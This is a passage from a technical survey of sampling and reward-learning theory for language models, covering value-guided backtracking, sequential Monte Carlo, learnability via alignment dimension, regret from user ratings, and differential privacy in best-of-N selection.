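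A bound on the error at every prefix is more than ordinary training can promise. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which requires only that, at each length, the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂ over the target's prefixes are at most 1 + ε_V. This theorem does not assume exact final weights either. After about H⁵ · (1 + ε_V)⁶ / δ⁴ turns, all but a fraction δ of the target's probability lies on responses that satisfy

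target probability ≤ (48 · H · (1 + ε_V)² / δ) · VGB's probability.

VGB may thus produce a good response much less often than the target does, but not exponentially less often. Best-of-N can make up the difference if someone can check the finished responses. For right-or-wrong rewards, the factor in brackets times log(1/δ′) is enough VGB samples to come within δ + δ′ of the target's success rate. (The published statement divides by the factor, but its proof requires multiplication.) With H = 100, ε_V = 0.1 and δ = δ′ = 0.1, that is about 134,000 samples, each taking on the order of 10^14 turns before constants, so the procedure is far too slow for practical use even though its running time is polynomial.

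Weaker conditions on the average error can fail completely. The earlier example with a hidden string showed that a small average error under the base model is not enough. Rohatgi and colleagues use a similar example to show the same for a small mean squared error in β · log V̂, even when it is small under both the base model and the target. In their example, V̂ gives prefixes that depart from the string the same values as those that follow it, and the prefixes it overrates are rare under both distributions. The condition on V̂/V rules this case out. The average of V̂/V under the target equals the base model's average V̂ divided by V(∅), so severe overrating raises it even on prefixes that are rare under the target.

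Underrating is easier to repair. If V̂ is never off by more than ε_V · V(∅), adding that amount to every value of V̂ satisfies the theorem's condition with 2ε_V in place of ε_V. This requires knowing V(∅), the base model's average final weight on the prompt.

### What backtracking gained in tests

In the experiments, the walk stops at the first finished response, which saves time but loses the theorem's guarantee. In the proof example, this version returns algebra 50% of the time, which is below the first-step bias of 67% but still above the correct rate of 40%.

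For one test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer to write balanced strings of round and square brackets. Square brackets made up 80% of the training data, so the model did badly at completing prefixes made only of round ones. They trained a value function on 10,000 completions of one such prefix and then drew 3,000 completions with each method.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct strings |
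|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Forward-only sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 4 candidates at each token | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Picking the best candidate at each token produced correct strings but little variety, while VGB had high accuracy and variety. The version with momentum, which tends to keep moving in the same direction, needed a fifth of the steps. But someone who can check finished strings could repeat forward-only sampling until it produces a correct one, which takes about 29 steps per correct string.

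The reason to spend more computation on VGB in that case is that it gives a more accurate distribution. On 12 openings, with exact final weights, the researchers compared each method's placement of opening brackets with the target's. VGB had a lower error than forward-only sampling on all 12, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. This advantage disappeared with momentum.

The gains were smaller on a programming task, in which a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for the other method. The difference was about two standard errors. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the test cases and on the number of distinct test cases.

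In another task, which needed no trained values, the same model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". It succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 ordinary attempts. Forward-only sampling blocks each forbidden token as it comes up, and one of its outputs contained the misspelling "hamburgars". VGB used a value of α^(H−h) for any prefix without an "e" and zero for the rest, where α controls how often it backtracks. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from forward-only sampling over a broad range of α.

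### Many partial responses at once

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N partial responses, called particles. One round has three parts:

1. Extend each particle by one step drawn from the base model.
2. Give each particle the weight V̂(y_{1:h}) / V̂(y_{1:h−1}), its new value divided by its old one.
3. Draw N particles with replacement, in proportion to these weights.

After the last round, the method returns one particle at random.

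With ten particles and exact values in the proof example, the first round typically produces eight algebra openings and two geometry openings. Each algebra opening has value 0.1 and each geometry opening 0.6, so the total weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 1.2. Resampling therefore leaves four algebra and six geometry openings on average. Copies of the same opening then develop separately.

If V̂ gives algebra a value of 0.3, about 6.7 of the ten particles are algebra after the first round. In the next round, a correct algebra proof gets a weight of 1/0.3 and a correct geometry proof only 1/0.6. Only a tenth of the algebra openings lead to correct proofs, so the expected total weights are 2.2 and 3.3, which is again 40 to 60. Dividing by the old value cancels the earlier mistake. With few particles, however, the correction is unreliable. If seven particles are algebra, there is a 48% chance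 that none of them leads to a correct proof. Once a type of opening disappears from the set, it cannot come back, whereas VGB can always return to the start.

### How consistent the values must be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the quality of V̂ by its Bellman error, the smallest ε_B such that every value is within a factor of 1 + ε_B of the average value one step later under the base model. An exact value function has a Bellman error of zero. They also assume that values at successive steps differ by at most a factor of L, which excludes scores of zero and therefore hard constraints like the ban on "e".

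They prove that no algorithm can do well on every problem that satisfies these conditions unless its running time is at least of order

(1 + ε_B)^(2H/3).

An algorithm does well if its output distribution is within a total variation distance of ⅓ of the target. It may sample next steps after any prefix and look up V̂, but it may only return a response whose steps it has sampled. In the proof, most of the target's probability is on responses that begin with the same unknown 2H/3 steps, and a search can try only a limited number of openings. At H = 100, the exponential is about 10^20 for a Bellman error of 1 and less than 2 for a Bellman error of 1/H. Without a bound on the Bellman error, the base of the exponential is L.

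For sequential Monte Carlo, they prove that a total variation distance of δ needs no more than

N = L⁶ · H · (1 + ε_B)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

particles. When ε_B is of order 1/H, the exponential factor stays bounded and the total work is of order L⁶ · H²/δ. The constants are large, though. With L = 2, H = 100, ε_B = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 12 million particles.

Sampling can take less than exponential time even when the Bellman error is not small. The lagging value function has a Bellman error of 0.86 at any length, but it is always within a factor of 2 of the true value, so VGB samples accurately in polynomial time. Zhu and Lu describe a small Bellman error as the only setting in which less than exponential time is possible, but their lower bound concerns only the hardest problem with a given Bellman error. Local errors still matter because they can multiply. With exact final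 weights, a Bellman error of 1/H keeps V̂ within a factor of about 2.7 of the true value everywhere, but with a Bellman error of 1, V̂ can be wrong by a factor of 2^H.

### Accepting or rejecting whole responses

Metropolis–Hastings correction, a standard technique for sampling, offers a way to fix forward-only sampling without deleting single steps. In the version that Zhu and Lu analyse, each step starts with a pool of candidates from the base model. The procedure picks one in proportion to V̂ and records its value divided by the pool's average value. The product of these ratios, q(y), measures how strongly the guidance favoured the finished response. The procedure then writes a second response in the same way and replaces the first with it with probability

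min(1, [g(y_new)/q(y_new)] / [g(y_old)/q(y_old)]).

As a result, responses that the guidance produces too often are less likely to replace others. In the proof example with the overrated algebra opening, a new algebra proof replaces a geometry proof only a third of the time, while a new geometry proof always replaces an algebra proof. Repeating this leads to the 40–60 split.

With a Bellman error of order 1/H, about log(1/δ) responses are enough to come within δ of the target, except in a rare failure event, whereas the number of particles in the paper's theorem for sequential Monte Carlo grows like 1/δ. However, the proof uses pools of order H² candidates at every step, which brings the total computation to order H³.

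*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of correction with sequential Monte Carlo. The method weights particles by their rewards so far and needs no trained value function. When resampling duplicates a low-reward particle, the method rewrites the particle's latest blocks, then samples a few continuations of both versions to decide whether to keep the change. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of MATH500, more than the same model achieved after reinforcement learning with GRPO, a widely used training algorithm.

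These results have no guarantee like those above. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues deliberately weight the particles with one target and accept changes with another, and they apply the correction only to some particles. The usual proof that a Metropolis–Hastings step preserves the target assumes a single target throughout, so it does not apply here.

### From worst-case to average closeness

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, show that sequential Monte Carlo doesn't need accurate values at every prefix. Let π*_h be the target's distribution over prefixes of length h, and let π̂_h be the distribution proportional to π_ref(y_{1:h} | x) · V̂(y_{1:h}). If C_step is step-level coverage, the output's total variation distance from the target is at most

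√(C_step/N) · (H + sum over h < H of √χ²(π*_h ‖ π̂_h)).

The chi-squared divergence at each length equals the product of the averages of V/V̂ and V̂/V under the target, minus one. The second theorem about VGB uses the same two averages. Under nearly the same condition, then, the theorem for particles guarantees an output distribution close to the target, while the theorem for VGB guarantees only coverage. However, the theorem for particles requires exact final weights. With C_step = 2, H = 100, a divergence of 1 at every length and δ = 0.1, it also requires about 8 million particles.

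A few prefixes whose value V̂ badly underestimates can make the chi-squared divergence infinite. A variant of the theorem ignores prefixes where π*_h exceeds M times π̂_h and adds their target probability to the error. For a fixed M, more particles cannot remove this part of the error.

When V̂ is within a constant factor of the true value everywhere, restarts make the method much more accurate. Golowich and colleagues multiply the average weights from all rounds of a run, which gives a low product if most particles reached dead ends. They accept the run's output with probability proportional to this product and otherwise start again. The number of particles needed then grows only with log(1/δ) and roughly in proportion to H.

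Ordinary sequential Monte Carlo has a surprising weakness when the values are exact. Forward-only sampling is then perfect with a single response, but sequential Monte Carlo needs at least of order √H particles to be accurate. It draws extensions without regard to V̂ and corrects them only by comparison with the other particles, which may all be poor. Golowich and colleagues fix this by accepting each proposed extension with probability

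V̂(y_{1:h}) / (η · V̂(y_{1:h−1})),

where η is large enough to keep this at most 1. They repeat until they have N accepted particles. The error is then at most the sum of √χ²(π*_h ‖ π̂_h) over all lengths, divided by √N, which is zero for exact values even if N = 1.

They also prove that a method of this kind needs more particles as responses get longer if it chooses them without using scores from later steps. Even when V̂ is within a constant factor of the truth, such a method needs more than log H / (4 · log log H) particles for sufficiently long responses. This lower bound is very weak. It is only about 1.3 at a million steps, while the known methods use a number of particles that grows at least in proportion to H.

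The table below compares the guarantees. "Close" means within δ of the target in total variation distance. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and step-level coverage.

| Method | Condition on V̂ | Total steps | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGB | Within a constant factor everywhere | H³ | Close |
| VGB | Accurate on average | H⁵/δ⁴ per sample | Coverage |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Bellman error of order 1/H | H²/δ | Close |
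| Sequential Monte Carlo | Accurate on average | H³/δ² | Close |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with restarts | Within a constant factor everywhere | H² | Close |
| Metropolis–Hastings correction | Bellman error of order 1/H | H³ | Close, outside rare failures |

The total number of steps can be a misleading measure of waiting time. Sequential Monte Carlo takes H rounds per attempt because its particles can run in parallel, while VGB's moves must run one after another.

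### Does a better sampler give better answers?

To test the theory, Golowich and colleagues needed a target they could sample directly. They used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under one prompt as the base model and the same model under another prompt as the target, so dividing the two probabilities gave the exact value of any prefix. With 32 particles, the sampling error rose with the inaccuracy of V̂ and with the distance between the base model and the target, as the theorem predicts. They used KL divergence to measure both the inaccuracy and the distance because they could not reliably estimate the measures in the theorem.

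The next experiments used mathematics problems, with a small Qwen2.5 model as the base model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score partial solutions. After 32 particles had finished, the method returned the one with the highest score. Over 100 runs per problem, it was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems. Results on two years of AIME problems were similar.

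But more accurate values did not lead to more correct answers. When the researchers made the reward model's scores sharper or flatter on ten problems, a larger chi-squared divergence often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores eliminate more wrong partial solutions but also miss some correct ones. Missing correct solutions makes it harder to reproduce the target, which includes all of them, but does not harm a user who needs only one.

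### From sampling error to regret

For the tilted distribution, sampling error converts exactly into a form of regret. Write J_β(π) for the average score under π minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), the objective that π_β maximises. The earlier identity for this objective gives, for any output distribution π̂,

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) = β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_β).

The KL-regularised regret is β times the sampler's KL divergence from the target. For the lagging value function with β = 1/H, forward-only sampling has a KL divergence of about 0.12 · H, so its regret is about 0.12 at any length. For VGB with exact final weights and values within a constant factor, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the regret by β · δ. Their proof bounds the chi-squared divergence, which is never smaller than the KL divergence. A bound on total variation distance alone would not give this result, because distributions close in total variation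 can still have a large KL divergence.

Total variation distance does limit the loss of ordinary expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a distance of δ changes the average by at most R_max · δ. Combining this with the earlier bound on the reward model's error gives, for any comparator π*,

true regret ≤ β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + √(C(π*) · ε_RM²) + √(C(π_β) · ε_RM²) + R_max · δ.

The KL term accounts for the regret from staying near the base model, and the two square roots account for errors in the score, one on the comparator's responses and the other on the target's. Better search reduces only δ. In the running example with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.44, of which sampling error contributes 0.01. The actual regret is about 0.05.

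If β is too small, sampling accurately from the tilted distribution can be harmful. In the running example with β = 0.01, that distribution's expected true reward is only 0.004, so any sampler within 0.01 of it in total variation distance has an expected true reward of at most 0.013. Best-of-40 approximates the distribution very poorly, yet its expected true reward is 0.858.

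## What can be guaranteed when the reward must itself be learned?

The theorems so far take r̂ as given, with some error ε_RM. If the reward has to be learned, a guarantee must also specify how much data is enough.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu study this problem when the true reward r* is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, and belongs to a known class of candidate reward functions. For almost every prompt, the base model writes an acceptable response with probability at least γ, so the base model restricted to acceptable responses has coverage of at most 1/γ. The learner trains on m prompts, each with N correctly labelled responses from the base model. It then sees N unlabelled responses to a new prompt and must pick an acceptable one. A class is learnable if, for any γ and any target failure rate ε, some finite m and N let the learner achieve ε with high probability, whatever the prompts,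 the base model and the true reward in the class.

Choosing N is the easy part. All N responses are unacceptable with probability at most (1 − γ)^N, which is below ε once N is at least (1/γ) · ln(1/ε). With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 47 draws are enough. (The exact minimum is 44.)

### What the learner needs to know

Learning r̂ from the labels and then running best-of-N can fail even when selecting an acceptable response is easy. Suppose each prompt has a hidden length limit, and a response is acceptable if it stays within the limit. If the limits for different prompts are unrelated, no amount of training data reveals the limit for a new prompt. However, the shortest candidate is acceptable whenever any candidate is, so the learner can simply choose it without any training data.

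Hanneke, Wang and Xu use an example of this kind to show that any yes-or-no score can fail if the learner fixes it before seeing the candidates. Suppose the word limit could be anywhere in a long range, and one candidate is exactly at the limit while the other is one word over. Such a score then picks the right candidate barely more than half the time. A graded score, such as minus the length, would work here, but whether graded scores are enough in general is an open question.

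A learner therefore doesn't need to know which responses are acceptable, only which of two responses to prefer when exactly one is acceptable. The alignment dimension of a class of reward functions measures how many of these preferences can vary independently. Given d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, there are 2^d ways to choose a winner from each pair. The class shatters the pairs if, for each of these ways, some reward function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs.

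Three versions of the length example show how this works:

- If every prompt has its own maximum length, the dimension is 0. No reward function accepts a longer response and rejects a shorter one, so no pair can go both ways.
- If one rule applies to all prompts, and it is either a maximum or a minimum length, the dimension is 1. A pair of 100 and 200 words can go either way, but its result determines whether shorter or longer responses are better everywhere.
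- If each of infinitely many prompts has its own rule, which may be a maximum or a minimum, the dimension is infinite.

The main theorem is that a class is learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. The VC dimension, the usual measure for right-or-wrong labels, is the largest number of responses that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is at least as large as the alignment dimension, because a class that shatters d pairs can give any labels to the first response in each pair. It can also be much larger, and in the first version it is infinite.

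Caution alone is not enough either. A cautious learner might return only a response that is acceptable under every reward function consistent with the data. Suppose the shorter of two responses is always the acceptable one, except on one unknown prompt where the longer one is acceptable instead. On a new prompt, either response could be the unacceptable one, so the cautious learner has nothing to return, even though always picking the shorter response would be wrong on at most one prompt.

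### A tournament of learned comparisons

Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that a finite dimension is enough by training a comparator. They take one random pair from each labelled set, discard the pairs whose labels are equal, and learn to predict which response is acceptable in each remaining pair. For a new prompt, the method applies the comparator to every pair of candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins.

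This works if the comparator is right about every pair with exactly one acceptable candidate. If B candidates are unacceptable, each acceptable candidate beats all of them and has at least B wins. An unacceptable candidate can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins. These bounds hold however the comparator ranks two acceptable or two unacceptable candidates.

The price is a very accurate comparator. The proof allows half of the failure rate for missing acceptable responses and half for wrong comparisons. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this raises N to 53. There are then 1,378 pairs, and the comparator may be wrong about a random pair at most once in about 276,000 cases. The number of labelled prompts needed is of order

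m ≈ (N²/ε) · (d + log(1/δ)),

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the alignment dimension and δ is the chance that the training data are misleading. That is about 281,000 prompts for each unit of d.

The lower bound uses d pairs of responses that the class shatters, and a coin flip decides the winner of each pair. The base model picks a pair at random and writes one of its two responses. The training data reveal at most m·N of the coin flips. If d is at least 4·m·N², all N candidates for a new prompt come from unrevealed pairs at least three quarters of the time. Any choice among them is then wrong half the time, so the average failure rate is at least 3/8. In a class of infinite dimension, such a problem exists for every m and N.

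The two bounds are far apart. With γ = ½ and ε = 0.01, N is 11, and the upper bound is of order 12,000·d labelled prompts while the lower bound is d/484. Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave open how many labelled prompts are needed, and whether one or two labelled responses per prompt would be enough for training. Two are enough, because their own procedure uses only one pair from each labelled set.

The theorem assumes binary rewards, error-free labels, and a true reward inside the class. Human raters disagree, and no one can confirm that a particular network architecture can represent what they want. A large reward model may also have a very high alignment dimension d. If d were a million, the upper bound would be about 280 billion labelled prompts.

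### Learning from correct answers alone

Many datasets contain only one good answer per prompt, such as a mathematician's proof, and no bad ones. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that such data can be enough to learn to answer correctly if the class of reward functions is finite. From m demonstrations, the paper's learner fails on a fraction of prompts of order log|R|/m, where |R| is the size of the class. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. Assuming a small class of reward functions is therefore weaker than assuming a small class of demonstrators, which also restricts how often each correct answer appears.

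For infinite classes of reward functions, demonstrations can be useless even when other feedback makes learning easy. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Under most reward functions in the class, answer 1 is always correct, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the prompt. Under one other function, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. The learner can find out which case applies by asking once whether 1 is correct, and can then give the same correct answer to every prompt. But if the demonstrator never gives answer 1, the demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell whether 1 is correct.

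Even when learning from demonstrations is possible, it can take many more examples than learning from complete lists of correct answers. If each prompt has at most ℓ correct answers, about ε^−ℓ demonstrations are enough for a learnable class, and some classes need that many. With complete lists, about 1/ε examples are enough for the same classes. For ℓ = 3 and ε = 0.01, this is a million demonstrations compared with a hundred complete lists, ignoring constants and logarithms.

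These learners must produce an answer themselves instead of choosing among candidates from a base model. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that, without a fixed limit on the number of correct answers, no dimension based on finite parts of the class can determine what is learnable. The alignment dimension is based on finite parts of the class and needs no such limit, so choosing among candidates also makes the theory simpler.

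### Learning from users' ratings

A deployed system could also learn from ratings of its own responses. In round t, a prompt x_t arrives, the system returns y_t, and the user gives a noisy rating of r*(x_t, y_t). The usual measure is cumulative regret, the total shortfall in r* from the best responses over T rounds. If it grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Regret on a single prompt instead measures how much a method with a fixed r̂ loses on that prompt. A cumulative regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds could mean a loss of 0.01 in every round, or a loss of 1 on each of 100 prompts and none on the rest.

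Treating each whole response as a separate option is infeasible. With K unrelated options, any learner has a worst-case cumulative regret over T rounds of order √(K·T), or of order T if T is smaller than K. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to sequences of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of n, where K is about n^L. For the 100-token responses counted earlier, the learner would need around 10^470 rounds before its worst-case average regret began to fall.

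Some structure must therefore connect the ratings of different responses. Shin and colleagues assume that adding the same token to two partial responses of equal length never widens the gap between their utilities:

|u(y followed by τ) − u(z followed by τ)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|.

They call this "diminishing distance with more commons". If utility is also linear in d known features of the text, their algorithm has regret of order L·√(d·T·log T), under a further condition on how the features of partial and complete responses relate. At each step, the algorithm greedily picks the token whose utility could be highest given the ratings so far.

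The theorem is weaker than it seems, because the paper also assumes that the first token at which a response departs from the best one changes utility by at most order 1/√T. Under the two assumptions together, the utility gap between the best response and any response of the same length or shorter grows by at most order 1/√T at each position, so the total gap is at most order L/√T. A system that learned nothing and always returned an empty response would therefore have a cumulative regret of at most order L·√T, which is no worse than the theorem's bound.

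A second algorithm handles a single repeated prompt without the linear features. It tries each possible next token many times, keeps the best and moves on to the next position. Its regret over T rounds is of order n·L·T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of possible tokens and L is the response length. With n = 50,000 and L = 100, this bound is below T only after more than 10^20 rounds.

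The assumption about shared tokens is also doubtful for ordinary language. "The drug is now" and "The drug is not" are about equally useful as fragments, but adding "safe" to both makes one true and the other false. Shin and colleagues tested the assumption on two datasets, using features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, the distance between two texts' features fell as the texts shared more final tokens, but the theorem requires the difference in utility to fall for every pair.

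### Logarithmic regret for a softer target

Cumulative regret can grow much more slowly if the aim is to sample from a tilted distribution instead of finding the best response. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, take as the target π*_β, the base model tilted by the unknown true reward. If π_t is the learner's distribution in round t, they define

sampling regret = β · (sum over t of KL(π_t ‖ π*_β)).

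By the earlier identity, this is the total shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, with the true reward in place of the score.

The penalised objective is flat near its maximum, so small errors in the estimated reward cause little loss. If every reward estimate in a round is within w of the true value, the loss in that round is at most w²/(2β), compared with about w when the aim is to find the best response. Since w typically shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, the total loss over T rounds grows like log T instead of √T.

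Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh analyse an optimistic method, which tilts by the highest rewards consistent with the ratings, and a Bayesian one, which tilts by a reward function drawn at random from those that the ratings make plausible. Apart from logarithmic factors, both have sampling regret of at most order

min(√(D·T), D/β),

where D measures the complexity of the reward class. For rewards that are linear in d features, D is about d². With d = 10 and β = 0.1, the second bound, which grows only logarithmically with T, becomes the smaller one after roughly 10,000 rounds. Simply tilting by a plausible estimate also gives logarithmic regret, but the bound has an extra factor of exp(R_max/β), about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and R_max = 1.

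*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) had already proved a logarithmic regret bound for an optimistic method, without assuming good coverage. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class, and the bound grows with the logarithm of the class's size. The 2026 paper extends such results to Bayesian sampling and to KL divergence in the other direction, which penalises the learner for missing responses that the target would return.

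A learner can have low sampling regret without having low ordinary regret. In the running example, tilting by the true reward with β = 0.1 returns a flawed response less than once in 800,000 attempts, but it returns a mediocre one about 6% of the time, and its average reward is 0.871. A learner with no sampling regret therefore falls short of the comparator by an average of 0.029 per round, or about 290 over 10,000 rounds.

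The theorems also assume that the learner can sample exactly from a tilted distribution in every round, which takes a lot of computation when β is small. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh leave the effect of approximate sampling to future work, along with experiments and a matching lower bound.

### Protecting the people who supply the ratings

Ratings can reveal personal values, and someone who queries a system repeatedly may be able to infer whether a particular rating was in its training data. Differential privacy limits this risk. A selection rule has privacy parameter ε_DP if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most exp(ε_DP). A smaller ε_DP gives more protection.

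*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury) shows that soft best-of-N, which adds Gumbel noise of scale β to the scores before picking the highest, is already differentially private. Suppose one person's data can change any score r̂ by at most Δ. Each response's weight, exp(r̂/β), then changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β), and so does the sum of the weights. The probability of selecting a response is its weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/β). Setting β = 2Δ/ε_DP limits this factor to exp(ε_DP), as differential privacy requires.

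For large N, *Privacy Without Regret* gives this rule the same regret bound as InferenceTimePessimism, up to a constant factor:

β·C + ε_RM²/β + √(C · ε_RM²).

The best β is therefore again ε_RM/√C, which matches the rate of the lower bound from Huang and colleagues. This β also provides enough noise for privacy if

ε_DP ≥ 2Δ·√C / ε_RM.

With ε_RM = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the threshold is about 0.8. The paper describes privacy above the threshold as free, but the user must still set β to ε_RM/√C, because using only the minimum noise that privacy requires increases the term ε_RM²/β. A more accurate reward model raises the threshold, to about 8 when ε_RM = 0.035.

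This result is compatible with the earlier finding that no β gives a tilted distribution the best worst-case rate, because the theorem assumes normally distributed reward errors, which rules out rare, severe ones. The proof also requires the errors to be independent of the true reward, although this is not among the theorem's stated assumptions. Under those conditions, the expected true reward never falls as the score rises, so adding noise cannot improve quality. The result shows only that privacy leaves the order of the bound unchanged. The number of draws required also grows exponentially with R_max/β.

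A second method in the paper adds normally distributed noise to InferenceTimePessimism, both to the estimated cut-off λ̂ and to each score in the rejection step. It doesn't need normally distributed errors, and with the best β its regret is at most of order

√(C · (ε_RM² + R_max·σ)),

plus a term that shrinks as N grows, where σ is the total noise level. Privacy therefore costs little when σ is well below ε_RM²/R_max. The privacy loss depends on how many candidates the method rejects before accepting one, so an early acceptance uses up less of the privacy budget.

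The researchers tested both methods on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini and 4,096 draws. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single sample, with standard errors of 0.8 to 1.2 points.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Noisy best-of-N | Noisy pessimism | Pessimism without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.18% | +0.32% | +0.81% | +0.85% |
| Gemma-RM | −1.87% | +1.15% | +1.68% | +2.00% |
| Llama-RM | +7.64% | +6.90% | +7.46% | +7.61% |
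| ArmoRM | +6.47% | +5.78% | +6.63% | +6.81% |

Noise prevented the losses with the two weaker reward models and reduced performance only slightly with the stronger ones. Noisy pessimism had the higher average in all 12 combinations of reward model and dataset, although most of the differences were within the margin of error.

The privacy this noise provides depends on Δ, a bound that must hold for every prompt and response. It is hard to establish for a neural network, because changing one rating may change the network's scores unpredictably after retraining. Privacy losses also add up over queries. In the paper's test of repeated use, counting the actual number of rejections allowed about three times as many queries as worst-case accounting, but the total budget was ε_DP = 50. With that budget, one person's data could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 5 × 10^21, which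 is almost no protection.
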